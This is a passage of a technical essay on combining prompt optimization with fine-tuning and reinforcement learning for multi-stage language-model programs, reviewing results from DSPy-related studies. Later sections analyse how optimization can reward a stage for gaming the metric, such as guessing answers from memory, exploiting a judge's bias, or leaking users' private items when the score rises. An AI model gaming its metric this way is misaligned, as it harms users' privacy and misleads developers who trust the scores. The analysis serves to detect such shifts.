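A newer experiment, *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), shows more clearly how the two kinds of tuning can complement each other. It used tool-using agents built on small Qwen3.5 models, and alternated weight training on the model's own successful runs with a search over the harness, which is the prompts plus the code that handles tools, feedback and stopping. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, harness search alone raised the share of runs that retrieved a document containing the answer from 26.9% to 60.6%, while weight training raised it only modestly. When a run had retrieved such a document,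 the model answered correctly up to 79.9% of the time after weight training, against 57.3% after harness search.

Each method fixed a different part of the task. Much of the retrieval gain came from code that reworked the query and controlled which documents came back, and a prompt optimizer cannot change that code. When Kim and colleagues restricted the search to prompts, alternating still beat either method alone on mathematics and chess puzzles, but it did worse than weight training alone on the Wikipedia questions.

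### A vendor's result on GPT-4.1

To support combining prompt optimization with fine-tuning, DSPy's documentation cites a result from Databricks, which sells the combination. In the 2025 post *Building State-of-the-Art Enterprise Agents 90x Cheaper with Automated Prompt Optimization*, the company's researchers tuned GPT-4.1 to extract structured records from long business documents and tested it on a subset of the company's own benchmark. Fine-tuning gained 1.9 points over the baseline, GEPA gained 2.1, and GEPA applied to the fine-tuned model gained 4.8.

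The combined gain is larger than the sum of the other two, which is encouraging. But these are a vendor's own figures, with no error bars for this comparison, and Omar Khattab co-wrote both the post and the 2024 paper. The order was W→P, so the result is evidence for combining the two methods rather than for alternating between them. It isn't evidence about multi-stage programs, because Databricks gives neither the number of stages in the system nor the source of the fine-tuning data.

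In the same post, GEPA alone brought gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to within 0.3% of the fully tuned GPT-4.1 at a fifteenth of the serving cost. This is a reason to try another model before training one.

### Whether the first prompt step still pays

The 2024 models did badly with plain prompts, so prompt optimization had a lot of room to improve their results. Several 2026 studies tested it on newer models, and their results depend heavily on the task.

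The closest comparison to the HotPotQA program comes from *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026), which optimized prompts for multi-stage programs without training any weights. With Qwen3-8B, GEPA raised the score from 40.3% to 63.3% on HotPotQA and from 33.7% to 53.3% on HoVer, which also requires several searches. Gains of about 20 points would still give a later fine-tuning step many more traces to train on.

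The prompt step does not have to be elaborate either. As a simple control, Chen showed a model random training examples, asked it for new prompts, and kept the one with the best validation score. In a single-seed comparison with GPT-4.1-mini, this matched GEPA's average over six benchmarks at 32% lower cost ($7.70 against $11.34), although GEPA scored 6 points higher on HotPotQA.

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result on HotPotQA. GEPA did not help either of the two larger models tested, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, both of which reason before answering. For Qwen, it tried alternatives and then returned the original one-line prompt.

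The two results are compatible because the tasks differ, despite their shared name. Giummarra and colleagues gave the model ten paragraphs, including the two it needed, while Chen's program had to search for its evidence. Larger models may also need less help with reading than small ones need with searching. Both the model and the task differed between the experiments, so we can't tell which mattered more.

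GEPA raised the scores of both larger models on competition mathematics, by 5.6 and 7.6 points. Some of DeepSeek's gain came from rules about answer format, such as giving exact values instead of decimals. A developer could often write those rules by hand after looking at a few failures.

*Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) reports no statistically significant accuracy gain from structured prompt search on frontier reasoning models. On one mathematics test, the model already solved all 60 problems. By contrast, *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports that GEPA raised mean accuracy on chess puzzles for six of eight models, though optimization also made all but one of the models more expensive to run.

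I still expect the first round of prompt optimization to help a small model in a program that has to search. It adds little to the score or the supply of traces when a strong reasoning model already succeeds on most training questions. Scoring the plain program takes little compute and gives a fair idea of which case applies.

### Long steps or short cycles

P→W→P runs each step to completion. Kim and colleagues compared that approach with shorter cycles. One long weight phase followed by one long harness search reached 43.0% on the Wikipedia questions and 15.6% on mathematics. Alternating in short phases reached 48.3% and 24.8%, and shortening the weight phase further raised the scores to 50.1% and 28.3%. They attribute the difference to long phases fitting one component too closely to a version of the other that is about to change.

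Phases can also be too short. With only two rounds of harness search per cycle, one mathematics run adopted a harness that had scored well by luck, trained the model to suit it, and became unstable.

There are two reasons for caution in applying this to an ordinary language-model program. The scores are somewhat optimistic, because each is the best that its run reached on the test questions. And "short" is relative, since a fifth of a pass through the training data was still more than 3,500 questions, with eight attempts at each, while the entire HotPotQA training set of 2024 had 1,000.

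The mathematics results also include a case where P should not go first. The untuned 2B model ran out of space in 96% of its responses, so nearly every candidate in the harness search scored zero and there was little basis for choosing between them. The search alone reached just 0.4% accuracy, but it began to work after a small amount of weight training. *p1* (2026) makes the related point that the effectiveness of prompt optimization depends on how the reward varies.

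### Choosing an order

DSPy lists P→W, P→W→P and W→P as common strategies and runs P→W→P by default. It describes P→W as "simple and often effective" but gives no rule for choosing among them. The best starting point for that choice is the expected number of successful traces, which is the number of training questions times the program's success rate.

No study has found the minimum number of traces that W needs. About 30 or 40 traces were not enough on Iris. Several hundred were enough to help Mistral on HotPotQA, but about 400 from plain prompts raised its GSM8K score by only 0.4 points. The thresholds below are my reading of these few cases.

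| Situation | Order to try | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights are not available for training | P, perhaps twice | P supplied most of the 2024 gain |
| Fewer than about 100 successful traces, even after P | P | P→W collapsed on Iris |
| Several stages, plain prompts mostly fail, and P yields a few hundred traces | P→W→P | Best for Mistral and Llama 2 on HotPotQA |
| One stage, and plain prompts already yield a few hundred traces | P first, then compare with W→P | W→P won narrowly on GSM8K |
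| Almost every run fails, and P finds nothing to improve | A short W on many sampled attempts, then P | The mathematics agents of Kim and colleagues |
| Thousands of training questions and a large budget | Short cycles of W and P | The schedule comparison by Kim and colleagues |

The case for W→P is the weakest of these. On GSM8K it led the best prompt-only strategy by 0.6 points for Mistral and 1.0 for Llama 3, both less than one standard error on a single run. But it avoids one prompt search, which is a good enough reason to choose it when the scores are this close.

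I would not use P→W as the final program unless short prompts are the goal. With Mistral on HotPotQA, it came within 1.3 points of P→W→P, possibly with no worked examples in its prompt. For a program that handles millions of requests, the shorter prompt could be worth the lower score. On Iris, P→W would have done very badly, so the developer should test the trained model with the exact prompt it will use.

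The budget includes the cost of serving the program as well as tuning it. In the mathematics tests of Giummarra and colleagues, GEPA's prompt increased Qwen's input from about 163 tokens to 1,414, and total tokens per successful response rose by 63%. Fine-tuning can also make a model more expensive to serve. Databricks estimated that GPT-4.1 with GEPA cost about 20% less to serve than the fine-tuned version, while combining the two cost about 22% more than fine-tuning alone. At 100,000 requests, serving already made up most of the total cost.

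Each further step also needs a validation gain large enough to believe. An optimizer that tries several candidates and keeps the best will appear to improve the program even if every candidate is no better than the original. Giummarra and colleagues approximate the size of this false gain as

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i\le k}\hat\Delta_i\Big]\approx\frac{\sigma_\Delta}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

where $k$ is the number of candidates, $n$ the number of validation questions, $\hat\Delta_i$ candidate $i$'s measured gain, and $\sigma_\Delta$ the standard deviation of the score differences between candidate and original on individual questions. In their DeepSeek run on HotPotQA, nine candidates and 100 questions gave a false gain of about 3.8 points. GEPA's actual validation gain was 1.3 points, and it disappeared on the test questions.

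The formula is only a rough guide. SkillOpt, another optimizer in the same study, edits a file of written instructions. It raised Qwen's validation score by 15.6 points but lowered its test score by 3.2. A developer choosing between P, P→W and P→W→P should therefore compare the finished programs on questions that none of the steps has used.

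## Training the stages by reinforcement learning instead

The weight step described so far trains only on successful runs. Reinforcement learning also uses failed runs, raising the probability of outputs from better runs and lowering the probability of outputs from worse ones. Ziems and colleagues adapted one such method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), to programs with several stages and released it in DSPy.

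### Scoring runs against each other

In its original form, GRPO has a model answer one prompt several times and compares each answer's score with the group's average. A program makes several different calls per run, so the multi-stage version needs a rule for deciding which calls to compare. Each training step works like this:

1. Draw a few training questions (four in the experiments).
2. Run the whole program several times on each question (12 times in the experiments).
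3. Score every run with the metric.
4. Group the calls for each question by stage and by order of call. All first calls to the query stage form one group, for example, and all second calls form another.
5. Give each call an advantage based on its run's score, and update the weights.

The advantage is the number of standard deviations by which a run's score lies above or below the group's mean:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

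Here $r_i$ is the score of run $i$ and $G$ is the number of calls in the group. For each group, training then maximizes

$$J(\theta)=\operatorname*{mean}_{i}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{t}\big[\,g_{it}-\beta\,d_{it}\,\big],\qquad g_{it}=\begin{cases}\hat A_i\,\min(\rho_{it},\,1+\epsilon) & \text{if }\hat A_i\ge 0\\ \hat A_i\,\max(\rho_{it},\,1-\epsilon) & \text{if }\hat A_i<0\end{cases}$$

where the means run over the calls $i$ in the group and the tokens $t$ of each call's output. $\rho_{it}$ is the probability of a token under the new weights, divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. A positive advantage rewards raising that ratio and a negative one rewards lowering it. The limits $1+\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$ remove the reward for moving the ratio any further in one update. $d_{it}$ measures how far the model has drifted from its original behaviour, and $\beta$ sets the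 size of the penalty for that. Averaging over each output's own tokens gives every call in a group the same weight, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning a stage that writes long reasoning counts for more.

Suppose the three-stage HotPotQA program runs four times on one question and only the first run answers correctly. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, which gives these advantages:

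| Run | Stage 1's query | Stage 2's query | Stage 3's answer | Score | Advantage of all three calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Useful | Repeats what is known | Correct | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Useful | Useful | Wrong | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Poor | Useful | Wrong | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Poor | Repeats what is known | Wrong | 0 | −0.58 |

This update makes stage 2's repeated search in run 1 more probable and its useful search in run 2 less probable, because every call receives the whole program's score. Similarly, every call in a successful trace passes the outcome filter.

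More runs will correct this error if it is due to chance. If useful second searches lead to more correct answers, they will have higher advantages on average, and stage 2 will learn to write them. But if the answer is the same with or without a useful second search, the average advantage will also be the same, and training will not bring stage 2 back to its role. Training will also reinforce a shortcut if it raises the score.

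### What changes compared with the outcome filter

The filter would have kept run 1, including its repeated search, and discarded the other three. Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of what the model did in those three, so a habit that usually ends in failure becomes rarer.

Reinforcement learning gets no training signal from a question on which every run gets the same score, because all the advantages are then zero. It therefore concentrates on questions the program gets right only some of the time, whereas the filter also keeps runs from questions the program gets right every time. Reinforcement learning can also use partial scores directly, such as the share of the needed pages that a search program found, which a filter has to convert into a pass or a fail.

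Reinforcement learning also generates new runs as the weights change. The 2024 weight step collected its 1,000 runs once, before training began. Ziems and colleagues trained for 750 steps, which comes to 36,000 runs, each generated with the current weights. The metric can therefore influence each stage far more often, whether that improves the stage or makes it worse.

With reinforcement learning, the optimized prompts can stay in place while the weights adapt to them, because the advantages supply the training signal.

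Unlike the runs in the table, real runs may call a stage different numbers of times, or stop because the program can't parse an output. When a run has too few calls to a stage, the algorithm adds copies of that run's other calls to the same stage. An incomplete run gets a fallback score, such as a penalty for bad formatting.

### PAPILLON and its metric

One of the three test programs has two stages with very different jobs. Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *PAPILLON*, wanted to let people use a strong commercial model without giving it their private information. A smaller model that the user trusts runs both stages:

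- **Prompt Creator:** reads the user's query and writes a request for the external model, leaving out private details.
- **Information Aggregator:** reads the external model's reply and the original query, and writes the final response.

The test data, PUPA, contains 901 real queries that people sent to ChatGPT or GPT-4, each with a list of the private items the query contains. One user wanted a friendly opening for an email to Sara, thanking her for calling back about access to a program. The first stage could ask for a thank-you email to an unnamed person, and the second could put Sara's name back in.

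The metric has two parts. For quality, a language model judges whether the response is at least as good as the one the user originally received. It judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, and the response also passes if the two verdicts contradict each other. Leakage is the share of the private items that appear in the first stage's request. DSPy's tutorial on training PAPILLON combines them as

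$$\mu=\frac{\text{quality}+(1-\text{leakage})}{2}$$

This metric checks the run's intermediate outputs, so it can penalize the first stage for breaking its main prohibition. The HotPotQA metric can't penalize any individual stage this way. But the formula gives its two parts equal weight, so a good response that leaks every private item scores 0.5, the same as a useless response that leaks nothing. In the tutorial's code, a run that crashes returns empty text, which would normally score 0.5 as well.

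Both stages still receive the combined score. The second stage sends nothing to the external model, but training makes its outputs less probable when the first stage leaks a name.

The quality judge is also noisy. Li and colleagues had crowdworkers evaluate 50 pairs of responses. The workers agreed with the judge on 65.4% of the pairs where it passed the response and 70.8% of the pairs where it failed the response. Reinforcement learning can average out random errors over many runs, but it will exploit any consistent bias in the judge's verdicts.

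Li and colleagues optimized only the prompts. Their own formula had a third term that rewarded the first stage for writing a proper request without a preamble. Their best version kept quality high for 85.5% of queries and leaked 7.5% of the private information. These results would score 89.0 on the tutorial's scale.

### Results on three programs

The other two tests were Banking77, a one-stage program that classifies bank customers' messages, and a version of HoVer with four rounds of search. The HoVer program alternates between a stage that writes queries and a stage that takes notes on the results. It calls each stage three times, so every claim produces six groups of calls. The metric is the share of needed pages that appear among the 100 pages the program returns.

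The table gives scores for Llama 3.1 8B / Qwen3 8B, averaged over three seeds, with the spread between seeds.

| Strategy | Banking77 | PAPILLON | HoVer, four rounds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 58.4 ± 1.4 / 64.6 ± 1.2 | 76.2 ± 1.3 / 78.3 ± 0.9 | 59.5 ± 2.2 / 60.6 ± 0.6 | 66.3 |
| MIPROv2 | 59.4 ± 0.4 / 65.9 ± 1.1 | 83.9 ± 5.6 / 78.1 ± 4.3 | 63.4 ± 3.0 / 69.3 ± 0.8 | 70.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 63.7 ± 3.2 / 64.9 ± 0.5 | 83.9 ± 0.5 / 83.3 ± 1.8 | 60.2 ± 1.2 / 71.0 ± 1.0 | 71.2 |
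| MIPROv2, then reinforcement learning | 63.7 ± 2.6 / 69.1 ± 1.8 | 86.5 ± 5.0 / 81.1 ± 4.1 | 68.3 ± 2.7 / 71.5 ± 1.5 | 73.4 |

Ziems and colleagues summarize this as relative gains of 11% (7.1 points) over the untuned programs, 5% (3.4 points) over prompt optimization and 3% (2.2 points) over reinforcement learning.

The gain over prompt optimization is more convincing. Adding reinforcement learning raised the score in all six cases, by between 2.2 and 4.9 points. In the 2024 experiments, P→W scored lower than P alone for two of the three models on HotPotQA. But those programs probably ran on plain prompts after training, whereas Ziems and colleagues kept the optimized ones. The better results could therefore come from reinforcement learning, from keeping the prompts, or from the different models and tasks. Ziems and colleagues did not run filtered fine-tuning on the same programs, which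 would have helped separate these explanations.

The case for optimizing the prompts before reinforcement learning is weaker. On the two multi-stage programs, nearly all of the average gain comes from Llama on HoVer, where the score rose from 60.2 to 68.3. Reinforcement learning alone had barely improved that program. Ziems and colleagues suggest that a weak starting program produces too few high-scoring runs to learn from, and that better prompts produce more of them. In the other three multi-stage cases, the combination raised the score by 2.6 points in one, raised it by 0.5 in another, and lowered it by 2.2 in the third.

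The loss was with Qwen3 on PAPILLON, which scored 83.3 with reinforcement learning alone and 81.1 with both MIPROv2 and reinforcement learning. MIPROv2 had not improved this program (78.1 against 78.3 untuned), so it gave training no better a starting point. The 2.2-point difference is also well within the spread between seeds, which on PAPILLON is between 4 and 6 points whenever MIPROv2 is used and below 2 when it isn't. The prompt search therefore seems to be the main source of the variation.

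Ziems and colleagues report only the combined metric for PAPILLON, so users can't see quality and leakage separately. A score of 83.3 could mean 75% quality with about 8% leakage or 90% quality with about 23% leakage. They did read some of the HoVer outputs and found that training had changed how both stages worked.

### Cost, and which order the experiment tested

Reinforcement learning took an average of 18.7 hours on two H100 GPUs, while MIPROv2 took 1.4 hours on one. Reinforcement learning therefore used about 27 times as many GPU-hours, and its average score was 1.2 points higher. DSPy's tutorial labels its reinforcement learning feature "extremely EXPERIMENTAL" and describes it as typically worse value than a prompt optimizer. In the tutorial's example, three hours of training with a 1.5-billion-parameter model raised PAPILLON's score from 54.6% to 60.0%.

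A better implementation might change this. Ziems and colleagues tried another version that treats each whole run as one unit, and it scored 75.3 on HoVer with Qwen3, compared with 71.0 for the main version. But they also changed the loss function and tuned the group and batch sizes, so the gain may have little to do with the grouping.

The combined programs followed the order P→W. MIPROv2 optimized the prompts once, and Ziems and colleagues then kept them frozen through training and testing. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a second round of prompt optimization would add after reinforcement learning, or how the trained weights would perform under a different prompt.

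Anyone repeating the experiment in DSPy should check the `exclude_demos` setting, which the tutorial switches on. The tutorial starts from plain prompts, so there are no worked examples to remove. If the setting works as it does in BootstrapFinetune, it would remove the examples from a program that MIPROv2 had already optimized.

### Optimizing the prompts during training

Tiwari and colleagues alternate much faster. They call the model's parameters "slow weights" and the prompts "fast weights", because changing a prompt takes little time and affects behaviour immediately. They aim to keep task-specific information in the prompts so that the parameters have to change less.

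In each cycle, GEPA first improves a set of four or eight prompts, testing them on the current model. Reinforcement learning then updates the weights for six steps with those prompts frozen, before GEPA starts again from the latest prompts and weights. Each problem gets eight runs, divided equally among the prompts. The advantages are computed from the mean and standard deviation of all eight rewards, so they reflect differences between the prompts as well as chance differences between runs.

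For comparison, Tiwari and colleagues also ran the P→W order, in which they optimized the prompt once with GEPA and then kept it fixed. The table gives Qwen3-8B's percentage of correct responses on CodeIO, where it predicts the output of a Python function, and HoVer-hard, where it writes a search query to find the pages needed to check a claim.

| Procedure | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, original prompt | 22.8 | 2.6 |
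| GEPA only | 30.2 | 10.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 41.4 | 19.7 |
| GEPA once, then reinforcement learning | 41.5 | 19.3 |
| GEPA every six steps | 43.7 | 22.9 |

Starting with a better prompt made no difference in the end, and neither did giving the single GEPA stage as much budget as the repeated ones used. This seems to conflict with the result of Ziems and colleagues for Llama on HoVer, but the head start from a better prompt may disappear with longer training. The CodeIO comparison used 1,100 steps of 256 runs each, about 280,000 runs, which is nearly eight times as many as Ziems and colleagues used.

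The order W→P did better. On 221 HoVer-hard test problems, reinforcement learning alone reached 16.4%, adding GEPA afterwards raised this to 19.3%, and interleaving the two reached 21.2%. The last gap is about four problems, so a developer who has already trained a model could get much of the benefit from one prompt search at the end.

Tiwari and colleagues also estimate where each method would level off by fitting a curve to its scores. On HoVer-hard, the estimates are 25.0% for interleaving and 17.3% for reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning scored 19.7% at its best checkpoint, which is above its estimate, so the 3.2-point gap in the table is a safer guide than the 7.7-point gap between the estimates.

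Running GEPA every 48 steps instead of every six lowered the score slightly, from 42.8% to 39.9% on CodeIO and from 22.9% to 20.4% on HoVer-hard. Kim and colleagues also found that short phases worked better in their experiments on agents. With six-step cycles, each training step on CodeIO took about twice as long as with reinforcement learning alone. However, interleaving matched the best score of reinforcement learning there in a third as many steps, so it needed about half as many runs in total.

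HoVer-hard uses a single model call, in which the model receives a claim and a summary of an earlier search and writes one query. The other tasks also appear to use a single call, so the results do not show what happens in a multi-stage program whose stages share weights but each have their own changing prompts.

The evolved HoVer-hard prompt shows how a stage's job can change as its prompt evolves. The original prompt was for writing one search query. The evolved one is many times longer. When a claim mentions a role such as "the drummer" without naming anyone, it instructs the model to "infer and include the likely person page(s)". The query then depends on a name the model recalls or guesses. That may be a good way to find pages, but the first stage in the HotPotQA design is supposed to avoid it. A developer can at least find this instruction by reading the prompt.

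### How far the weights move

Tiwari and colleagues measured how much training had changed each model's behaviour. For their medical question-answering runs, they sampled responses from the trained model and compared the probability of every token under the trained and base models:

$$\widehat{KL}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

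Here $x$ is the question and $N$ is the number of tokens. A value of zero means the models behave identically. After 500 steps, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model had moved by 0.071 with reinforcement learning alone and by 0.059 with interleaving. It scored higher with interleaving (77.9% against 74.6%). At equal scores, the 8-billion-parameter models trained with interleaving had moved up to 70% less than those trained with reinforcement learning alone. On mathematics, however, the two methods moved the model equally far. Tiwari and colleagues think the starting model for mathematics was too poor at following instructions to benefit from the prompts.

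The medical measurements were taken without the evolved prompts, so the figure is a useful estimate of what remains in the weights once those prompts are removed. However, it may understate how much the model has changed under the prompts it will use. An average over all tokens can also hide a large change in a few of them. For example, if stage 2 of a program started repeating searches, only a few words per run might differ.

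Tests that crossed weights with prompts show that the two depend closely on each other. On HoVer-hard, the trained weights scored 11.6% with the original prompt, the evolved prompt scored 10.6% with the base weights, and the two together scored 21.2%. On CodeIO, the interleaved weights scored 43.1% with their prompt and 25.1% without it, close to the base model's 22.8%. A model trained by reinforcement learning alone, with the original prompt throughout, scored 38.1%. Keeping the evolved prompts during training therefore left much of the performance dependent on them, and deleting one may lose most of what the training gained.

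Interleaved training also left models better able to learn a new task. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, a model could no longer learn HoVer-hard, and its score stayed near zero for 400 steps. A model given interleaved training on mathematics learned HoVer-hard almost as well as the base model did.

Staying close to the base model does not seem to fully explain this kind of benefit. In another test, a model that learned three tasks in a row with reinforcement learning reached only 20.4% on the second task, CodeIO. Adding a penalty for moving away from the base model left that score almost unchanged, at 20.2%. One prompt search at the start of each task raised it to 34.2%, and interleaving raised it to 40.6%.

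### Changing the prompts at every step

*Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) updates prompts and weights in the same step. The method runs the model under several system prompts, which are general instructions placed before the task, and uses those runs both to update the weights and to rank the prompts. A frozen copy of the model then reads the runs from the best prompt and proposes an edited version of it, which is added to the pool of prompts. Results were worse when the model being trained wrote the edits.

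Compared with reinforcement learning alone, this raised DeepSeek-V3.1's score from 56.3% to 60.6% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and from 38.8% to 45.1% on a harder set of problems. Zhang and colleagues also report that it beat prompt evolution followed by reinforcement learning on AIME 2025, consistent with Tiwari and colleagues' finding that a single early prompt step is not enough. On questions that required searching, it raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 44.2% to 48.6%, but the test had only 64 questions, so the gain is about three questions. As in Tiwari and colleagues' work, one prompted model did each task, without separate stages.

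Zhang and colleagues suggest that the prompts come to hold knowledge that can be put into words, while the weights hold skills that come from practice. They see it as an advantage that people can read and correct the prompts. For example, they found a rule about pairing points in a graph that recommended "efficient paths", and they wrote a corrected version that requires a pairing with the smallest possible total length.

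Correcting a bad rule in the prompt does not change the model's weights, and the model may have trained under that rule for many steps before someone notices it. Zhang and colleagues train under several prompts at once so that the weights do not depend too heavily on any one of them, which may limit the damage. They did not test whether the model stops following a rule after someone corrects it, and they leave open whether such self-rewriting systems are safe.

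## Checking whether each stage still does its job

Filtered fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and prompt search usually use the whole program's score to evaluate every stage. That score can rise while a stage starts doing something other than the job its designer gave it, so a developer has to test the stages separately.

### Better at the job, different, or doing another job

In the Key deer run, stage 1 searched for "ear surface area" when it should have looked for a deer that illustrates Foster's rule. Tuning could change that query in several ways. The queries below are invented.

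| Change | Stage 1's new query | Judged by its role |
|---|---|---|
| Better at the job | "Foster's rule North American deer" | Searches for what the question depends on |
| Different but acceptable | "Which North American deer illustrates Foster's rule?" | Looks for the same pages in another form |
| Another job | "Key deer Florida Keys" | Contains the answer, which the model must have recalled because stage 1 receives only the question |

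Only the last change is a role shift. Stage 3 could write "Key deer" after any of these queries, and each run would then score 1 on exact match. Exact match checks only the final answer, so neither testing more questions nor seeing a higher average score would distinguish the three cases.

A query built on a remembered answer can work very well if the memory is right, but if it is wrong, the search returns pages about the wrong animal and stage 3 uses them as evidence. The program also becomes less sensitive to its documents, so correcting a page may not correct the answer. Some developers might still accept an educated guess as a search technique. They should then say so in the stage's role description, because the same behaviour can be a shift away from the stage's intended job in one program and normal in another.

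Role shifts can also start when an optimizer attributes an error to the wrong stage. *TextResNet* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in prompt optimizers that pass written criticism backwards through a program. When a search fails, the criticism may push the answer stage to invent the missing facts, even though that stage faithfully reported the passages it received. The criticism may also change a working search stage when the mistake was in the answer stage.

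### How selection spreads a behaviour

Suppose that stage 1 puts a remembered answer into its query in 10% of runs. Those runs succeed 60% of the time, and the others succeed 30% of the time. Out of 1,000 runs, the outcome filter keeps 60 with this off-role behaviour and 270 without it. The behaviour therefore appears in 60 of the 330 kept traces, or 18%.

In general, if $p$ is the share before filtering and $s_{\text{off}}$ and $s_{\text{on}}$ are the two success rates, the share $p'$ after filtering satisfies

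$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{s_{\text{off}}}{s_{\text{on}}}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here each round doubles the odds. If training reproduces the filtered share exactly, two further rounds bring it to 31% and 47%.

| Rounds of filtering and training | Runs with the off-role behaviour | Program's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 33.0% |
| 1 | 18% | 35.5% |
| 2 | 31% | 39.2% |
| 3 | 47% | 44.1% |

No stage has become better at its job. The score rises by 11 points only because the program runs the shortcut more often.

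The calculation makes three assumptions:

- **Training copies the share exactly.** A small adapter trained on few traces may learn less. Low-temperature sampling can distort the share too, because the model then nearly always writes its most likely query. A behaviour could stay rare for several rounds and then spread quickly once it becomes the most likely choice.
- **The success rates stay the same.** If training also improves ordinary searches, the shortcut loses some of its advantage.
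- **The advantage is the same for every question.** The model may recall answers mainly for famous subjects, where an ordinary search would have succeeded just as often. The filter would still keep many of those traces because it favours easy questions. But the behaviour would spread only if the model carried it over to harder ones. GRPO avoids this particular problem by comparing runs on the same question.

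If the behaviour makes no difference to success, its share stays at 10%, apart from random variation. If it lowers the success rate from 30% to 20%, its share falls to 6.9%, 4.7% and 3.2% over three rounds. It does not disappear, because some of the runs that contain it still succeed.

Prompt optimization also selects from successful runs. If 18% of the kept traces contain the shortcut, a random set of three traces has a 45% chance of including at least one that does. The optimizer then compares the sets by score, which further favours the shortcut if it raises the score. P→W→P selects from successful runs three times, so a behaviour has several chances to spread even in one alternation. A worked example and a weight update may increase its share by different amounts.

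### What reinforcement learning changed in the HoVer program

Ziems and colleagues chose examples from their HoVer program's outputs where the trained program had found more of the needed pages than both the untuned and the prompt-optimized versions. They present the changes as improvements but do not claim that the changes explain the overall gain. Because the researchers selected successes, the examples can't show how common the changes are or what the stages do when the program fails.

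The query stage is meant to find the next most essential clue for checking a claim. For a claim about the actors Jessica Stroup and Alex Wise, the untuned stage wrote a full question that retrieved none of the three needed pages. The prompt-optimized stage searched for "Alex Wise Iron Fist character" and found two. After reinforcement learning, the stage wrote "Alex Wise Jessica Stroup Kyle Iron Fist Marvel Cinematic Universe" and found all three.

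The stage still seems to do the same job, only better, when it writes search queries as keywords. Ziems and colleagues think keywords suit the program's retriever, ColBERTv2. The stage may therefore need more tuning if a developer installs a retriever that works better with sentences, but that is normal when a stage is adapted to a particular tool.

Another example is harder to judge. The claim was that the host of a show featuring the LA Urban Rangers had voiced a character called Backson in an animated film. The untuned stage clearly failed, declining to search because it considered the claim already supported. The trained stage wrote "Huell Howser California's Gold LA Urban Rangers Backson Winnie the Pooh 2011".

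The claim does not name the host, the show or the film. The stage was using evidence well if those names came from the notes on an earlier search, but if they came from the model's memory, it was searching for an answer it had already assumed. The published example does not include the notes that would show which happened, and the metric can't distinguish the two cases because a lucky guess can also retrieve the needed pages. The stage's written instruction does not prohibit guessing.

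The note-taking stage is supposed to record what the program has newly learned from the search results. One claim was that Manning Field was named after the quarterback Eli Manning. The untuned and prompt-optimized versions recorded this as fact before any retrieved passage had confirmed it. The trained version instead noted that the search results did not mention it. In another example, the trained version recorded that the results did not give a Chinese city's exact location or area.

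Leaving out the unsupported statement is an improvement under any reading of the role. Recording gaps is a new and helpful use of the field, because the next query can look for what is missing. But the program also returns these notes as `key_facts`, so a person or another program might read them as established facts. The designer could accept the change and rewrite the role, or add a separate field for open questions.

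### How a combined score can reward a leak

The instruction for PAPILLON's first stage is to write a request that doesn't let the external model learn private information about the user. The metric is less strict because it gives quality and leakage equal weight.

In the email to Sara, the private items are her name and two abbreviations, FRC and IPAEP. Suppose the first stage starts to include IPAEP to identify the email's program to the external model. Leaking one of the three items lowers the score by 1/6, while passing the quality judge raises it by 1/2. The leak therefore raises the average score if it increases the chance of passing by more than 33 percentage points.

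The same could happen across a whole test set:

| | Quality | Leakage | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 10% | 85% |
| After training | 90% | 16% | 87% |

An optimizer would select the trained program even though it leaks 60% more private information. The first stage is supposed to prevent these leaks, and it does this less well after training.

The opposite shift could also go unnoticed. The first stage might send the external model a harmless but useless request, leaving the second stage to answer from the user's original query alone. This would leak nothing, and the score could be high if the smaller model answered well, but the external model would contribute nothing, which defeats the purpose of the program.

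The metric already computes quality and leakage, so reporting them separately would take almost no extra work. Separate scores would reveal the first of these shifts, but someone would have to read the requests to find the second.

### Do shared weights blur the roles?

Training all stages through one adapter could blur their roles, because each stage's updates affect the others. Several experiments compare shared weights with separate ones in multi-agent systems, whose agents have fixed roles much as stages do.

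*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (Park, Cho and Lee, 2026) trains the system closest to the HotPotQA program. A searcher collects passages over several turns, and a generator writes the answer. With Qwen3-8B, a LoRA adapter shared by both roles did slightly better than separate adapters early in training, perhaps because each role benefited from what the other learned. Separate adapters later did better, and the gap kept growing, which Park and colleagues attribute to greater specialization and less interference.

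The advantage varies by task in *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025). *Stronger-MAS* trained pairs of agents by reinforcement learning, rewarding each agent for both its own work and the team's result. The coding pair was a programmer and a tester, and the mathematics pair was a reasoner and an agent that used tools. The table averages each pair's scores over three tests in its subject.

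| Task and model | Shared weights | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, Qwen3-1.7B | 14.4 | 16.8 |
| Coding, Qwen3-8B | 31.4 | 32.6 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B | 24.3 | 22.3 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 47.3 | 51.2 |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that separate weights help in coding because the two roles are very different, whereas the mathematics roles overlap and can benefit from shared training. The 8B model's mathematics result does not fit this explanation well. Two of the three mathematics tests have only 30 problems each, so the averages are quite uncertain.

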